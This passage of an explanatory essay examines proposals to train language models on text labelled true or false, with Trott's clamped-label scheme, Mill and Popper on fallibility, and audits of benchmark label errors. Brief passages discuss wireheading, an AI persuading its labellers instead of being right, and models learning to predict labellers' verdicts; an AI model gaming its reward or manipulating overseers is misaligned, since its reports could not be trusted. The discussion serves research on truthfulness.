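# Labelling Text as True or False for Training: Can Any Annotator Be the Authority on Truth?

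## What does it mean to train a model on text marked true or false?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This procedure doesn't take truth into account, so a false sentence that many people write affects the model more than a true one that few people write. One proposed remedy is to mark some of the text as true or false so that the model can learn the difference.

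A *truth label* marks a statement as true, false or something in between. The *labeller* is whoever assigns the label. This could be a crowdworker paid by the item, an expert, a professional fact-checker or another model. Machine-learning researchers call the labels that a training run or test treats as correct *ground truth*. The term is a little unfortunate, because these labels can be wrong.

*Truthfulness* means saying what is true, and *honesty* means saying what one believes to be true. A doctor in 1800 who recommended bleeding for a fever was usually honest but was not truthful. For language models, *Alignment for Honesty* (2024) proposes that a model should answer a question if it has the knowledge and decline if it doesn't. In the paper's illustration, a model names the wrong author for a research paper. After training for honesty, it apologises and declines to answer, but still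 names the right authors for a more famous paper. The hard part, as the paper notes, is finding out where a particular model's knowledge ends. Labelling a statement true or false doesn't require this information, because the labeller compares the statement with the world, or with what they take the world to be, rather than with the model's beliefs. So training on truth labels aims at truthfulness, and any gain in honesty is a by-product.

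### Why a text predictor repeats falsehoods

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes two language models that are asked what happens if you break a mirror. An early, weak model answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The advanced model gives the worse answer because it is better at predicting what people write, and people who write about breaking mirrors are very often writing about the superstition.

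TruthfulQA, a 2021 paper, introduced a set of test questions that invite popular misconceptions. It used the term *imitative falsehoods* for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks of the time. The paper suggested that training on some objective other than imitating web text held more promise than scaling up alone. Those scores are now out of date, and because the questions have been public for five years, a high score from a current model may partly reflect memorised answers.

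Imitation doesn't explain every false answer. In the honesty example, the model probably filled a gap with a plausible but wrong author's name, and cleaning up popular misconceptions in the training text wouldn't prevent that error.

Imitation also does more damage in some areas than in others. A commenter on Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that web pages on how to prove there are infinitely many primes are mostly correct, because the proof is standard and few people bother to fake it. A model that favours the most likely continuations should therefore usually get it right. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one on the internet is fictional or wrong, and a good predictor will produce similar blueprints. Another commenter added that what people would want from a very advanced AI is more like the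 fusion blueprints than the proof.

### Trott's proposal

Trott had argued in that post of 12 July 2024 that a good enough language model needs no rewards or punishments, and that it would be enough to prompt it to act as its creators would have wanted after careful thought. Commenters replied that a text predictor continues a prompt with the kind of text that would follow it on the internet, rather than obeying it.

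Four days later, on 16 July 2024, he posted his first statement of the labelling idea in *Recursion in AI is scary. But let's talk solutions* (2024). About a month after the first post he gave it the name "Truthful Language Models" and filled in some mechanics in a further thread. Put together, the scheme goes like this:

1. Labellers take some of the text on the internet, which Trott puts at around a trillion words in all, and mark it "true" or "false". Everything else counts as "unknown".
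2. The developer puts a special token (a symbol reserved for this purpose) carrying the label in front of each paragraph, or each sentence. Trott also allows for a "mixed" token.
3. The developer trains the model to predict text as usual. Because the tokens are now part of what the model reads, it picks up which sorts of text tend to follow which label.
4. When the model generates text, the software supplies the "true" token as part of the prompt and again at every paragraph break. Trott calls this clamping the label.

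A little probability shows what clamping would do in a model that had learned its training text perfectly. Write *c* for the prompt and *x* for a possible continuation. By Bayes' rule,

P(*x* | *c*, "true") ∝ P(*x* | *c*) × P("true" | *x*, *c*).

The first factor on the right is the ordinary prediction, how often the internet continues *c* with *x*. The second is the probability that *x* would be labelled "true". Suppose that 80% of continuations of the mirror question give the superstition and 20% mention broken glass, and that labellers who check them all mark 5% of the superstitious ones and 90% of the broken-glass ones "true". The products are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. With the label clamped to "true", the model gives the broken-glass answer 0.18/(0.04 + 0.18), or about 82%, of the time, up from 20%.

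The second factor in the formula contains the labeller's verdict and no separate term for the truth, so any error the labeller makes carries into the product. Clamping also reweights continuations to which the model already gives some probability. That suits the mirror example, where the right answer is on the internet but outnumbered by wrong ones. The fusion plant is much harder, because the model would have to give some probability to a blueprint that nobody has written and then predict that a labeller would approve it.

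Trott granted that others had probably thought of the scheme before him. One commenter on the July post had come across it in private conversations with other AI researchers, and expected that labelling the source and reliability of training data would "help a lot" without fully solving the problem. Some experiments have tested whether models respond to such tags.

### Three places where a truth label can enter training

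Trott's tags go into the pretraining text. Trott also sketched a variant in which a language model does the labelling. A program sorts a large web collection into clusters of similar documents. The language model reads a random sample from each cluster and writes a description that includes an estimate of factual validity. The developer then attaches that description to every document in the cluster, as context that the model under training reads but never has to predict. This takes much less work than checking paragraphs one at a time, but it is much coarser, since a careful article and a careless one on the same subject could get the same description.

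Developers can also use labels later, during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples. They may train the model on questions with answers that labellers have marked true, or train a classifier, a model that only judges whether a statement is true. A classifier can filter pretraining text or choose among several draft answers. In either case, developers hope that what a model learns from a modest number of labels will generalise to statements nobody labelled. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines an ambitious version of that hope, in which developers train on easy tasks, or without outside labels, to get truthful outputs on tasks beyond human ability.

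The third way labels can enter training is as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a labeller (or a model trained to predict the labeller's verdicts) scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Trott opposes this because he worries about *wireheading*, a term from experiments in which rats could press a button that stimulated the reward centres of their own brains, and pressed it for days while ignoring everything else. He argues that an AI with enough influence over its human teachers could similarly control its own reward.

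A commenter objected that most people know about wireheading and don't do it. Another comment pointed out that developers who train chat models on human feedback include a penalty (the KL-divergence term) that limits how far the model can drift from its pretrained behaviour. Trott answered that developers normally use such penalties to earn more reward on new cases. He argued that wireheading is the optimal policy whenever some available action yields maximum reward, rather than a training glitch. He conceded that he had no mathematical proof, and he softened the wording of his post.

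If a model is rewarded whenever a labeller judges its statement true, it gets the same reward for persuading the labeller as for being right. Training on tagged pretraining text mostly avoids this problem, because the labellers judge text that existed before the model did, so the model can't influence their verdicts. That advantage would shrink if developers later labelled the model's own output and trained it on that too, which they would be tempted to do to improve the system.

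### The objection, in four parts

All three routes need someone to decide what is true. The standard objection is that this labeller would have to be the only authority on truth and always be right, and that no such labeller exists. This objection combines four claims.

1. **The labeller must be infallible.** A commenter on Trott's later thread assumed as much in passing, writing that producing enough "perfectly labeled data" didn't seem plausible.
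2. **The labeller must be the only authority.** The model gets one "true" token, so it seems that one party must control what the token means. The fear behind this claim is political as much as technical: *Truthful AI*, a long report on truthfulness standards for AI systems, mentions censorship and propaganda and warns that avoiding them "might take careful attention".
3. **Every text must have a definite truth value.** The same commenter noted that "individual tokens don't have truth values". Trott replied that they don't need them, since the label can go on a paragraph or a sentence. That settles the point about tokens, though plenty of paragraphs have no clear truth value either. Ad Fontes Media's *AI Struggles to Detect False Information* argues that truth and falsehood aren't binary and that what counts as true changes over time. (The company rates news sources, so it has a commercial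 interest in truth being hard for machines.)
4. **Enough text must be labelled.** Language models train on so much text that no workforce could check it all.

The claims are independent. A state censor can be the sole authority and be wrong about nearly everything, and an infallible labeller would still not know whether to mark a novel true or false. Each claim can defeat the scheme only if the scheme requires the thing in question and that thing is unattainable. It's easy to show that nobody is infallible, but a critic must also show that the scheme needs an infallible labeller.

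### How much text needs a label?

Of Trott's claims, readers challenged the one about how much labelled data is needed. In a later thread, where Trott asked why his proposal had drawn so little interest, a commenter said that big AI companies train on large amounts of poor data because they can't otherwise get enough, and that "a similar amount" of perfectly labelled data was implausible. Trott replied that the commenter had missed the words "some of", and that labelling a fairly small share of the data would be enough so long as the model could learn "the concept of right and wrong" from it. The commenter agreed that they had misread him and said the idea now made more sense.

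The arithmetic supports Trott here. In the mirror example, suppose the labellers check one paragraph in a thousand, picked at random, instead of all of them. Both products shrink by a factor of a thousand, so their ratio stays the same and the clamped model still gives the plain answer 82% of the time. Having fewer labels only makes the ratio harder for a real model to estimate.

Which paragraphs the labellers check matters more. Fact-checkers tend to check popular errors. If the labellers check the superstitious paragraphs ten times as often as the plain ones, with the same accuracy as before, the products become 0.40 and 0.18 (times the same small fraction). The plain answer then falls to 31%, because the mistaken "true" labels on the superstition outnumber the correct ones on the plain answer. So a developer who labels a small share of the text should choose it at random or correct for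 how it was chosen.

Labelling one ten-thousandth of a trillion words would mean checking 100 million words, or a million paragraphs of a hundred words each. At half an hour per paragraph, that would take about 500,000 hours, or 250 people working a thousand hours a year for two years. This would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. Ad Fontes Media says that no large collection of text labelled for degrees of truth exists, but that labelling is probably necessary despite the difficulty.

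It is unclear whether a million labelled paragraphs would teach a model anything about the rest of the text. Trott says it "shouldn't take long", but he assumes a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a human does. In the July post on prompting, he said the systems of the day needed a thousand times more. His reply therefore rebuts the claim that all the text needs labels, but it doesn't show that labelling a small share is enough for the models developers have.

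The evidence on that is encouraging but somewhat shaky. Canavan and colleagues report that training on easy tasks and training without labels have both improved accuracy on a wide variety of tasks. They also argue that the test datasets may make these methods look better than they are, partly because the datasets, unlike much real-world data, often have no feature more prominent than truth. Such features are common on the open internet. True paragraphs may be better spelled, drier in tone, or more often from an encyclopedia, and a model could match the labels quite well by learning to write like an encyclopedia. Labellers could correct this by deliberately including well-written falsehoods and badly written truths, but not by adding more labels of the same kind.

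## Does marking a text as true claim that one cannot be wrong?

Even a small, well-chosen set of labels has to come from someone, and everyone makes mistakes. People who think this rules out truth labels rarely spell out why. In full, their argument might go like this:

1. Anyone who marks a text "true" asserts that what the text says is true.
2. Anyone who asserts that something is true claims that they can't be wrong about it.
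3. A label in the training data decides the matter for everyone who later uses the model.
4. Nobody is infallible, so nobody should claim to be, or decide what is true on everyone else's behalf.
5. Therefore, nobody should mark text "true" for a model to learn from.

An annotator who marks a text "true" is asserting what it says, and any annotator can be wrong. The weak points in the objection to such labels are the assumptions that asserting something means claiming to be infallible and that a label decides the matter for other people.

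### Confidence without infallibility

A person can consistently claim that Paris is the capital of France and admit that they could be wrong about it, because the claim is about France and the admission is about themselves. Historians do something similar when they assert every sentence in a book whose preface says that some errors surely remain.

Suppose a labeller has a 99% chance of being right about each of 1,000 statements, and her mistakes are independent. She has good reason to stand by each label, but she should also expect about ten of them to be wrong. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. *Fallibilism* is the philosophical view that people can have good reasons for a belief, and even know it to be true, without being immune to error.

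Marking a text as true does not claim that one cannot be wrong. The idea that it does probably gets its appeal from the phrase "if you know it, you can't be wrong". That phrase is true only in the sense that we don't call a false belief knowledge. It doesn't make the knower infallible, just as the fact that nobody can both win and lose the same race doesn't mean the winner couldn't have lost.

### Mill on silencing opinions

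In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume that they are infallible. They may be sure that the opinion is false, but they treat their own certainty as absolute and stop everyone else from judging.

Mill didn't think agreement within a group helped much. People who distrust their own judgement tend to trust "the world" instead, by which they mean their own party, church or social class. He wrote that the accidents of birth that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Whole ages have also held opinions that later ages found absurd.

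This argument seems to rule out too much, because fallible people could hardly do anything if they weren't allowed to act on their opinions. Mill set out this objection himself. Governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have judgement in order to use it, and they can be sure enough for practical purposes without being absolutely certain. On this objection, a government may therefore ban an opinion that it honestly judges to be false and dangerous.

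Mill answered that people assume "very much more" when they ban an opinion than when they merely act on what they believe. People can presume that an opinion is true because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has managed to. If they instead assume that it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it, they destroy their own grounds for confidence. On his account, human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need discussion as well as experience because few facts are clear without explanation. He said that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it.

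Mill wrote that people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the opposing case, not when they merely feel sure of the answer. So his argument doesn't support the claim that every assertion is a claim to infallibility, but it is relevant to what a developer does with a label.

In Trott's scheme, text marked "false" stays in the training data, so the model still learns what it says and could describe the rejected view to a user who asked. A developer who uses a classifier to remove false text comes closer to Mill's censor, because the model may never encounter the rejected view. Clamping the label to "true" lies between the two, since users would ordinarily see only answers of the kind labellers approve of. How far users can still judge for themselves depends on whether they can ask for the opposing case, consult other sources and challenge the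 labels. A chatbot that competes with other chatbots, libraries and newspapers leaves them much freer than a law against dissent would, though less so if most people get most of their information from it.

### Popper on sources without authority

The idea that labels need a single authority has a different weakness, which is that the proposed authorities can be wrong. In his British Academy lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1960) criticised a long tradition of looking for the ultimate source of knowledge. Empiricists had chosen observation, and rationalists such as Descartes had chosen the intellect. But eyewitnesses who try hard to be accurate still make many mistakes, and Descartes got his physics wrong even though he built it on ideas that seemed clear and distinct to him.

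Popper gave the example of a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister has decided to return to London several days early. A reader who doubts it could try to trace the source. The editor mentions a telephone call from the Prime Minister's office, so the reader asks who took the call, then how that person knew that the voice belonged to an official. Each answer raises more questions. It would be much easier to ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office and ask about the plans, which would test the claim itself rather than its source. Popper made a partial exception for history, where testing a claim often means examining documents and where they came from.

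Karl Popper concluded that there are many sources of knowledge and that none has authority. He proposed asking how people can hope to detect and eliminate error, instead of which sources are best. He compared this to politics, where he thought it was better to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage than to ask who should rule. The same change helps with truth labels, because we can often say how someone would find out that a label is wrong, even though there is no satisfactory answer to the question of who is qualified to say what is true. For instance, if labellers have marked both a statement and its negation "true", at least one label is wrong, and people can notice this without any special authority.

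Popper preferred testing claims directly, but a labeller with half an hour for a paragraph about malaria won't run a clinical trial. She will look things up instead, and Popper said that most of what people know comes from being told things and from reading. She can use an encyclopedia as evidence without assuming that it is correct.

Popper also argued that the idea of error only makes sense if there is a truth we can fail to reach. He pointed out that people can go on believing in the rule of law while knowing that judges make mistakes about the facts of a case. They could hardly believe in it if they thought there were no facts, because a judge could then be neither right nor wrong about who committed the crime. Labellers, too, can only make mistakes if there is a truth to be mistaken about, so their fallibility can't show that truth labels are meaningless.

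He also saw a danger in the opposite view, that truth is "manifest", or plain to anyone who looks honestly. If it were, people who disagreed would have to be prejudiced or wicked. And because the truth is often far from plain, somebody would have to keep announcing what it was. A developer who thinks labellers can simply see whether a text is true could make a similar mistake, by blaming every disagreement on carelessness and letting a supervisor's opinion settle it.

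### Being right and having good reason

What makes a label correct is different from what entitles someone to give it, though the two are easily confused. The statement "Leeches cure fevers" is true if leeches cure fevers, regardless of the labeller's training, sincerity or evidence. Those affect whether she has good reason to mark the statement "true".

Mill's own example shows that a well-justified label can still be wrong. When he chose Newton's physics as a model of well-tested belief in 1859, a careful labeller would have had excellent grounds for marking it "true". A century later, Popper pointed out that Einstein had shown that Newton's theory might well be mistaken despite its enormous success. Physicists now treat the theory as a very good approximation that breaks down at speeds close to that of light, so the label would have been, strictly speaking, wrong. A label can also be correct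 without being justified. A labeller who marks statements by tossing a coin gets about half of them right but has no grounds for any of the labels. Popper quoted the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that a man might utter the final truth by chance and still not know it.

Mill and Popper don't quite agree on how entitled anyone is to call a claim true. Mill thought that a person who had sought out and answered every objection had a right to trust his own judgement over that of people who hadn't. Popper held that there is no criterion of truth, and that his own assertions were guesses he invited others to refute. Either view lets a labeller mark a text as true without being certain, if the label means "this has survived the checks we were able to make".

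The term "ground truth" blurs this distinction. *Position*, a paper which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, traces the term to remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites. There it meant measurements made on the ground, as opposed to interpretations of data collected from a distance. The paper also quotes a broader definition, which covers any data "considered to be accurate and reliable" and used to calibrate a model. In machine learning, by contrast, developers may simply assume that the labels are correct. Unlike measurements on the ground, which can be used to check a satellite image, these labels can't be used to check anything until somebody has checked them.

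### The case of the leeches

In an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, a commenter took the opposing view, arguing that a society calls something "true" when most of its members believe it. The commenter wrote that if a sixteenth-century society had used the methods in *Truthful AI*, its AI would have told people to cure fevers with leeches. On this view, such methods make AI systems conform to majority opinion, which works for mathematics and basic observations but fails on anything even slightly controversial.

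This refutes itself as an account of truth. If "true" meant "accepted by the majority", the sixteenth-century AI's claims about leeches would be true, and there would be nothing wrong with the AI. The example shows an error only because leeches don't cure fevers, whatever most people thought.

But the commenter's worry doesn't depend on that definition. Even if truth has nothing to do with majority opinion, labellers can only rely on their own beliefs and evidence, which in the sixteenth century would have supported treatment with leeches. Asking them to mark only what was really true wouldn't have helped, because they thought they were already doing so. Adding more labellers who had read the same medical books wouldn't have helped either. A model trained on their labels would match them very well and give dangerous advice.

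A more academic version of the criticism appears in Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth machines*. They examined InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and released in 2022. Forty English-speaking workers judged the model's answers, and OpenAI used those judgements to train it further. The article argues that this process combined several notions of truth that philosophers usually keep apart:

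- **Consensus**, on which a statement is true if people agree on it. Pretraining favours whatever claims are common in the text.
- **Coherence**, on which a statement is true if it fits with others. Given the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, the model put a probability of 99.12% on "mortal" as the next word about Socrates.
- **Pragmatism**, on which a statement is true if it is useful. OpenAI wanted answers that were helpful and harmless as well as truthful.
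- **Correspondence**, on which a statement is true if it matches reality. The workers knew that objects fall downwards and that unicorns don't exist, and they presumably judged answers accordingly.

The finished model gives all its answers in the same confident tone, so a user can't tell whether it gives an answer because it is common on the internet, because it sounded helpful, or because a worker knew it was correct. Munn and colleagues argue that training turns conflicting ideas about truth into a single product, and that the company's values and its users' preferences largely determine the result.

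This describes well how a label can come to mean several things at once, but it doesn't show that the process is incoherent. Someone who thinks that truth is correspondence with reality can still count wide agreement, consistency and practical success as evidence. Problems arise when these conflict, say when the more helpful-sounding answer is the less accurate one, and no record shows which consideration the annotator followed. Labelling answers "helpful" instead of "true" doesn't avoid the difficulty either. When people wanted to protect certain beliefs for being useful rather than for being true, Mill replied that usefulness is just as open to dispute, so their argument only moves the assumption of infallibility from truth to usefulness.

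One of the article's own experiments gives some reason for confidence in human judgement. Munn and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT to complete "Two plus two equals" 100 times each. Larger models were more likely to get it wrong, in some cases about a quarter of the time, and "five" was a common error, presumably because of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Training on human feedback removed the error from all but one of the models. The test covers a single sum that every worker could do, so it is weak evidence about disputed subjects. Still, people corrected a falsehood that the models had picked up from text, and they didn't have to be infallible to do it.

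*Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that data are never raw, and so the truths that computers extract from them are never wholly objective. People do choose what to label, which categories to use and which cases to leave out, but the resulting labels can still be wrong, just as a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature even though people chose where to put it and which scale to print on it. In a preprint of their article, Munn and colleagues mention medical AI models that unexpectedly failed in real healthcare settings because the ground truth left out the practical knowledge doctors gain over years of work. The failures exposed a gap in labels that people had constructed. The published article accepts that claims can be tested against reality, however imperfectly people understand it, and warns that extreme forms of the view that truth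 is socially constructed lead people to deny any claim at all.

### What a training run can't check

The objection is much stronger when it concerns the training procedure instead of the labeller. *Loss* is the number that training tries to reduce, a measure of how far the model's output is from the target. For a classifier that gives a statement probability *q* of being true, the usual loss is

−log *q* if the label is "true", and −log(1 − *q*) if the label is "false".

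Like the formula for clamping, this one has no term for whether the statement is true. Suppose that 95% of sixteenth-century labellers mark "leeches cure fevers" as "true". A classifier that gives the statement a probability of 95% has an average loss of about 0.20 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives it 5%, which is much closer to the facts, has a loss of about 2.85. Training therefore pushes the second classifier towards the labellers' mistake. Researchers have formalised the related worry that training could favour a model that predicts the labeller's verdicts over one that reports what it believes.

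*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a model called LatGPT, trained on vast amounts of church text. In one response, LatGPT honestly reports its belief that the earth doesn't go round the sun, which it holds because the Pope has said so. In another, it treats astronomical observations as better evidence than the Pope's announcements and says that the earth might go round the sun, depending on how well the theory predicts future observations. The second response shows better reasoning, but if the labellers defer to the Pope, they will mark the first response "true", and training will favour it.

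A sixteenth-century physician who read that leeches cure fevers could, in principle, have left some patients untreated and compared the results. Popper's newspaper reader could ring the Prime Minister's office. Both could check what they had read against the world itself. Training on fixed labels includes no such check. A model with a search engine or a code interpreter can look things up when it answers a question, but this doesn't correct the labels it was trained on.

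The labeller may also have had doubts that a plain "true" doesn't record, so a tentative guess and a well-tested result enter the loss in the same way. She never claimed to be infallible, but a developer who trains on her labels as they stand treats her as if she were. If a label is wrong, someone has to discover the error by other means and correct it before the next training run.

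## How often are truth labels wrong?

Researchers measure how often labels are wrong by rechecking some of the labels in a finished dataset. Most of these audits cover *benchmarks*, sets of questions with an answer key that developers use to score models. Auditors have found faults in about 3% of the items in one set of short factual questions and in over 20% of a sample of labelled dialogue. Many of the faults lie in the question rather than in the labeller's knowledge. Labels that developers collect cheaply for training probably contain more errors than benchmarks do, because benchmarks are small and many people rely on them.

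### Short factual questions

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, is among the easiest kinds of text to label. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One paid labeller wrote a question with a single, unchanging answer and linked to a web page that supported it. A second labeller answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the labellers' sources came from at least two websites.

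A third labeller then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, picked at random. A model compared these answers with the key and counted 56 mismatches. Wei and colleagues checked the mismatches by hand and found that the model had misjudged 15. In another 13, the third labeller had given an incomplete answer or contradicted the source they cited. The other 28 came from real problems in the dataset, so Wei and colleagues put its error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't say whether it meant the driving or the flying distance between two cities. Sometimes reputable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in 2014 and 2015.

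So half of the apparent errors came from the checking. The check could also have missed errors, because nobody had a reason to recheck the 944 questions where the third labeller matched the key. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and if an article gives a wrong date, three labellers who consult it will agree on it. Requiring a second website helps only if that site didn't copy the first.

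A later audit, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), first cut the set to 1,218 questions, mainly by dropping near-duplicates and rebalancing the topics. It then compared the key with the original links and with answers from models that could search the web. It removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and another 44 whose numerical answers the sources didn't support to within 5%. These 145 questions made up 12% of the 1,218, four times the earlier estimate.

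The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Haas and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that three leading models got wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so faulty questions look hard. Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong, that all three models fail every question with a wrong key, and that they all fail 40% of the others. Among the questions that all three fail, the share with wrong keys is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.40), or about 7%. A developer who keeps only the hardest questions will therefore have a larger share of wrong labels, unless somebody checks them.

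Both audits started from questions that two people had already agreed on. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean benchmark of the same kind, gives figures from an earlier stage. The developers dropped 338 of the first 1,501 items, or 23%, because workers on different crowdsourcing platforms disagreed about them. Experts then rejected 226 of the 1,164 that remained, or 19%, even though the workers had agreed on them. An item can fail such a review for reasons other than a wrong answer.

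### Whether a source supports a statement

A *factual consistency* label records whether a text agrees with a given source. This is easier to judge in one respect, because the labeller has the evidence in front of them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) audited 160 random examples from each of four such datasets.

They gave every example to four language models, with four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities that the models assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent". When the resulting answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again. They worked independently, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and then discussed the cases where they disagreed. If the models agreed with the original label, it stood without further checking.

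| Dataset | What labellers judged | Models disagreed with label | Label found wrong | Lower bound for whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries of news articles | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia sentences | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small samples. Some of the errors were very simple. In BEGIN, the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled as unsupported, even though the source text identified Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016.

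About 84 of the 640 labels (13%) were wrong. When the models and the labels disagreed, the models were wrong slightly more often. But in disagreements where the models gave their own answer a probability above 95%, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Careless crowdworkers don't explain the two highest rates, which were in MNBM and BEGIN. In the preprint of the study, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) report that three people labelled each example in these datasets, after training in two pilot studies, and that the majority label was used. Labelling VitaminC took much less judgement, because its writers composed most of its claims to be either true or false according to a given sentence.

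Untrained workers did much worse. When three workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged 100 examples from each dataset, they agreed 60.5% of the time, which sounds better than it is. Researchers usually correct for agreement by luck with a statistic called *kappa*:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The workers' kappa was 0.07, which implies that people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 57% of the time. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.49 on the disputed examples before they talked, and 0.85 afterwards. These examples were probably harder than average, but 0.49 is still low for the people whose verdicts decided which labels were wrong.

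Correcting the labels raised the language models' measured accuracy. GPT-4 rose from 73% to 83%, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on similar data, fell from second place to eighth out of nine. Nahum and colleagues conclude that many supposed mistakes by language models are mistakes in the labels.

They are probably right, but the design of the audit exaggerates the gain. A label could change only if the group of models disagreed with it, so every correction moved the answer key towards the models' joint answer. Nobody rechecked the wrong labels that matched the models' own errors, and correcting those would have lowered the models' scores.

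### Answer keys written by experts

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from textbooks, exams and other sources online. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14 experts checked 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and looked up the original source where they could. They found faults in more than 9%. The estimate for the whole benchmark, which accounts for the subjects' different sizes, is 6.49%.

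The 6.49% includes unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no correct option or several, as well as wrong keys, so the rate of wrong keys is lower. The rate of faults also varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions had some fault, and about 30% had the wrong answer in the key. Gema and colleagues suspect that many of these errors were introduced when the questions were extracted from a textbook. Some of the law questions relied on American law but didn't mention it. In formal logic, one question had (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as the correct answer and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as a wrong one, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

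These faults lowered scores considerably. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% in virology on the full set of questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults. Anyone who relied on the lower scores would have thought that the models knew little virology.

Three of the experts also checked the same questions in five error-prone subjects to see whether they agreed on which were faulty. Their agreement (kappa) was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, where proofs and calculations leave less room for disagreement, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

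Harder questions are also harder to check. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test advanced models. Other researchers had already documented errors in it before *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically verified and revised it. Even in mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, someone first has to find the mistake. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The share of wrong answers may be lower, because some errors can be in how a problem is stated.

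### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Researchers rarely have known correct answers for political claims, so they compare the verdicts of different fact-checking organisations. In 2013 the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat many ambiguous political statements as if they were plain matters of fact. Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in 2015 that different organisations usually reach the same verdict when they check the same claim. This agreement is evidence against the verdicts being arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because fact-checkers who rely on the same experts and documents can make the same mistake.

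In a 2018 comparison of PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, Chloe Lim found that the two organisations rarely checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

A larger comparison in 2023, by Sian Lee and colleagues, matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After allowing for small differences in the ratings, they found only one real conflict. Lim counted that kind of small difference, such as "half true" against "mostly false", as disagreement. Snopes also checks many viral rumours, which are often simply false.

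Suppose a governor correctly says that unemployment halved while she was in office, but most of the fall came from a national recovery. Two fact-checkers who know this can still disagree about whether to call her statement "mostly true" or "half true", because they differ over how much weight to give the misleading suggestion that she was responsible. They have no such judgment to make about an invented quotation. The scale probably also adds a little to the disagreement, since a fact-checker can rate a "half true" statement too high or too low but can only rate an outright falsehood too high.

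### Slips, shared errors and ambiguity

Two datasets with the same error rate can contain different kinds of errors. A *random error* doesn't depend on the statement's content, as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button. A *shared error* follows a pattern, and many labellers would make it, for example because they believe the same myth. In a case of *ambiguity*, the statement has more than one reasonable reading, so a label counted as wrong may be right under one of them.

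Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate several sources of disagreement by treating labelling as a kind of measurement. They describe a label as a true value combined with various errors. For labeller *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, their basic model is

Y(*i*, *j*, *t*) = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*).

- **μ(*j*)** stands for the true label of the item.
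- **β(*j*)** is the difficulty of the item. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard for everybody, because either the bird or the cage could be the talker.
- **ρ(*i*)** is the labeller's lasting tendency to get things right or wrong. Someone without medical knowledge might always mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures "false".
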